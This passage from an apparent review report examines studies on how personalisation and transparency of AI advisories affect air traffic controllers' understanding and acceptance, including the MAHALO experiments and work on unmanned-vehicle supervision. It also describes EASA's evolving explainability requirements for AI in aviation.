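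Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, tested both factors with controllers in Italy and Sweden. First, each controller solved 36 simulated conflicts without AI. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers received advisories of three kinds:

- Personal advisories followed the controller's own habits.
- Group advisories came from a model trained on the solutions of many controllers.
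- Optimised advisories came from a model that ignored controllers' preferences and aimed to keep aircraft apart with little deviation from their routes.

The display also had three levels. The lowest showed only the advised heading as a line. The middle level added a diagram of which headings and speeds would lead to a conflict. The highest added text that explained the solution and stated the *target separation*, the distance the system aimed to keep between the aircraft.

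Each controller experienced all nine combinations in two traffic scenarios. After responding to an advisory, controllers rated the statement "I can understand why the system suggested that solution" from 1 to 6 while the simulator was paused. They separately rated their agreement with the advisory and how closely it resembled what they would have done. Few other studies ask about a single decision with such a suitable item and at a time when answering does not interfere with the work.

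#### What conformance did

The personal advisories partly failed. The researchers had too little data to train a model for each person, so they based the advisories on patterns in each controller's earlier solutions, but many controllers had not been consistent. In one Italian scenario, controllers rated the optimised advisories as more like their own solutions than the personal ones. The similarity ratings are therefore a better guide to conformance than the researchers' labels.

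By that guide, controllers agreed more with advice that resembled their own. In the same Italian scenario, they agreed most with the optimised advisories and generally accepted them unchanged. They agreed least with the group advisories in the first Swedish scenario and with the optimised ones in the second. They often changed the advisories they agreed with least before accepting them.

In Sweden, understanding ratings followed the same pattern and differed reliably across the nine combinations in both scenarios (p < 0.001 and p = 0.002). In the first scenario, with the simplest display, the middle half of the ratings ran from 3 to 6 for group advisories and from 5 to 6 for personal ones. In the second scenario, the optimised advisories seemed hardest to understand. No two combinations differed reliably in pairwise tests, so it is less certain which ones produced the overall result. In Italy,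 understanding ratings did not differ reliably.

This fits an earlier experiment by Hilburn and colleagues, which Westin and colleagues describe. Sixteen controllers received replays of their own past solutions, disguised as advice from a machine. They accepted this advice more often, and responded to it faster, than advice that differed from their own solutions.

#### What transparency did

Transparency had no reliable overall effect on any measure, and its apparent effect was negative. In the first Swedish scenario, the middle half of the ratings for the poorly understood group advisories ranged from 3 to 6 with the simplest display and from 3 to 5.3 with the fullest one.

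Westin and colleagues suggest that stating a target separation lets controllers compare it with the one they prefer. They divided the controllers by whether their usual separation was close to the optimised advisory's target or further from it. In one Italian scenario with the fullest display, the controllers who were closer to the target reported better understanding (p = 0.031).

Controllers who would have chosen a different target separation rated their understanding of the advisory lower, which is odd because both groups had read the target on the screen. They may have known what separation the system was aiming for but not why anyone would want it. Or they may have used the understanding item to express disagreement, even though they had a separate item for that. An evaluator could find out by asking controllers to state the system's reason in their own words before they give a rating.

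The comparison of groups is only suggestive. It involved 84 tests, covering seven measures, two scenarios, two countries and three displays. Eleven tests reached significance, compared with about four expected by chance. Some of the differences are probably real, but nobody can tell from the p-values alone whether the difference in understanding is one of them.

Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should help a controller make an informed judgement about the advice, and that better understanding need not increase acceptance. This is a good standard for evaluating explanations, because a successful explanation can lower acceptance. If it reveals that an advisory leaves less separation between aircraft than the controller considers safe, she should reject the advisory.

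In a 2025 study by Fennedy and colleagues, cited by Cartocci and colleagues, controllers valued explanations mainly when they had to document a decision or when their judgement conflicted with the AI's. They often did not need an explanation when the advice matched their expectations. A control centre could therefore show the simple display by default and let the controller open the explanation, which participants in the Toulouse study also wanted.

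### Supervising several unmanned vehicles

A person who supervises several drones, boats or ground robots has a similar job. An AI agent may propose which vehicle to send on each task, and the supervisor accepts the plan or chooses another. Researchers often describe the agent's display with a three-level model of transparency that Chen and colleagues published in 2014. The examples below are invented.

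| Level | What the display shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's plan and current actions | Drone 3 will inspect the boat |
| 2 | The reasons for the plan | It is the closest vehicle with a camera |
| 3 | The expected outcome and its uncertainty | It should arrive in 6 to 9 minutes, but its battery may run low |

Experimenters usually add the levels one after another, so a level 3 display includes everything from levels 1 and 2.

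Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, had people direct a mixed group of vehicles with an agent that recommended a best and a second-best plan for each mission. In three of the eight missions, its best plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intentions. As the agent became more transparent, people made better decisions and rated the system as more trustworthy and more usable. Neither workload nor response time increased.

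The results may differ from MAHALO's because the tasks differed. When the agent's plan was wrong, a supervisor who saw the reasons for it could notice what the agent had not taken into account. In MAHALO, the optimised advisories were all meant to give a separation of more than 6 nautical miles, and controllers differed mainly over how much more they wanted. An explanation is less likely to settle a difference in preference like this than to help someone find an error.

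*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments from safety-critical fields. Transparency tended to improve people's performance and awareness of the situation without adding to their workload, both when they responded to an agent's proposals and when they supervised it. The effects varied with the task, the kind of agent and how well designers had integrated the information into the main display.

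None of these outcomes is a rating of comprehensibility, although the usability ratings in the vehicle experiment come close to being one. The results are therefore evidence that showing reasons can improve decisions, but weaker evidence that supervisors can judge how well they understand those reasons.

### What the European aviation regulator asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has changed its definition of explainability in a way that matters for ratings. *Requirements for Explainability and Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Collaborative Work* (Theis, Jentzsch and colleagues, 2023) quotes an older version, which requires "understandable and relevant information" on how an AI application reaches its results. The version that Cartocci and colleagues quote also requires the information to be "reliable", with an appropriate level of detail and appropriate timing.

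A controller's rating is evidence of whether the information is understandable to her, and further rating items could cover its detail and timing. But if "reliable" in the definition means faithful, her rating is not evidence of reliability, and a developer who submitted only high ratings would leave that part of the definition without evidence. The definition names no test and does not mention subjective ratings.

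EASA's guidance is still changing. Issue 02 of its concept paper on AI covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. It places explainability for developers and for analysis after operations under AI assurance, and has a separate chapter on human factors. This division fits the conclusion of Theis and colleagues, who reviewed 48 articles, that developers need information about a model's internal workings, while end users need information about its results and behaviour.

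In 2026, EASA released a proposed Issue 03, open for comment until 12 August. It adds more automated systems, including some that operate with no human user present, so nobody would be there to rate their decisions as they happen.

Binding rules are developing separately. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the EU AI Act, according to EASA's consultation page. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the framework to individual areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference list the regulations on air traffic management and on controllers' licences among those to be amended.

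In a paper for a September 2026 conference, EASA writes that the level of explanation should suit the safety and operational context, and that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The context differs even among controllers. Cartocci and colleagues note that tower controllers need very short explanations they can act on at once, whereas en-route controllers have more time to explore. A rating from an en-route simulator is therefore poor evidence of how well an explanation would work in a tower. In either setting, the evaluator should hide the explanation after the few seconds or minutes a controller would have in practice.
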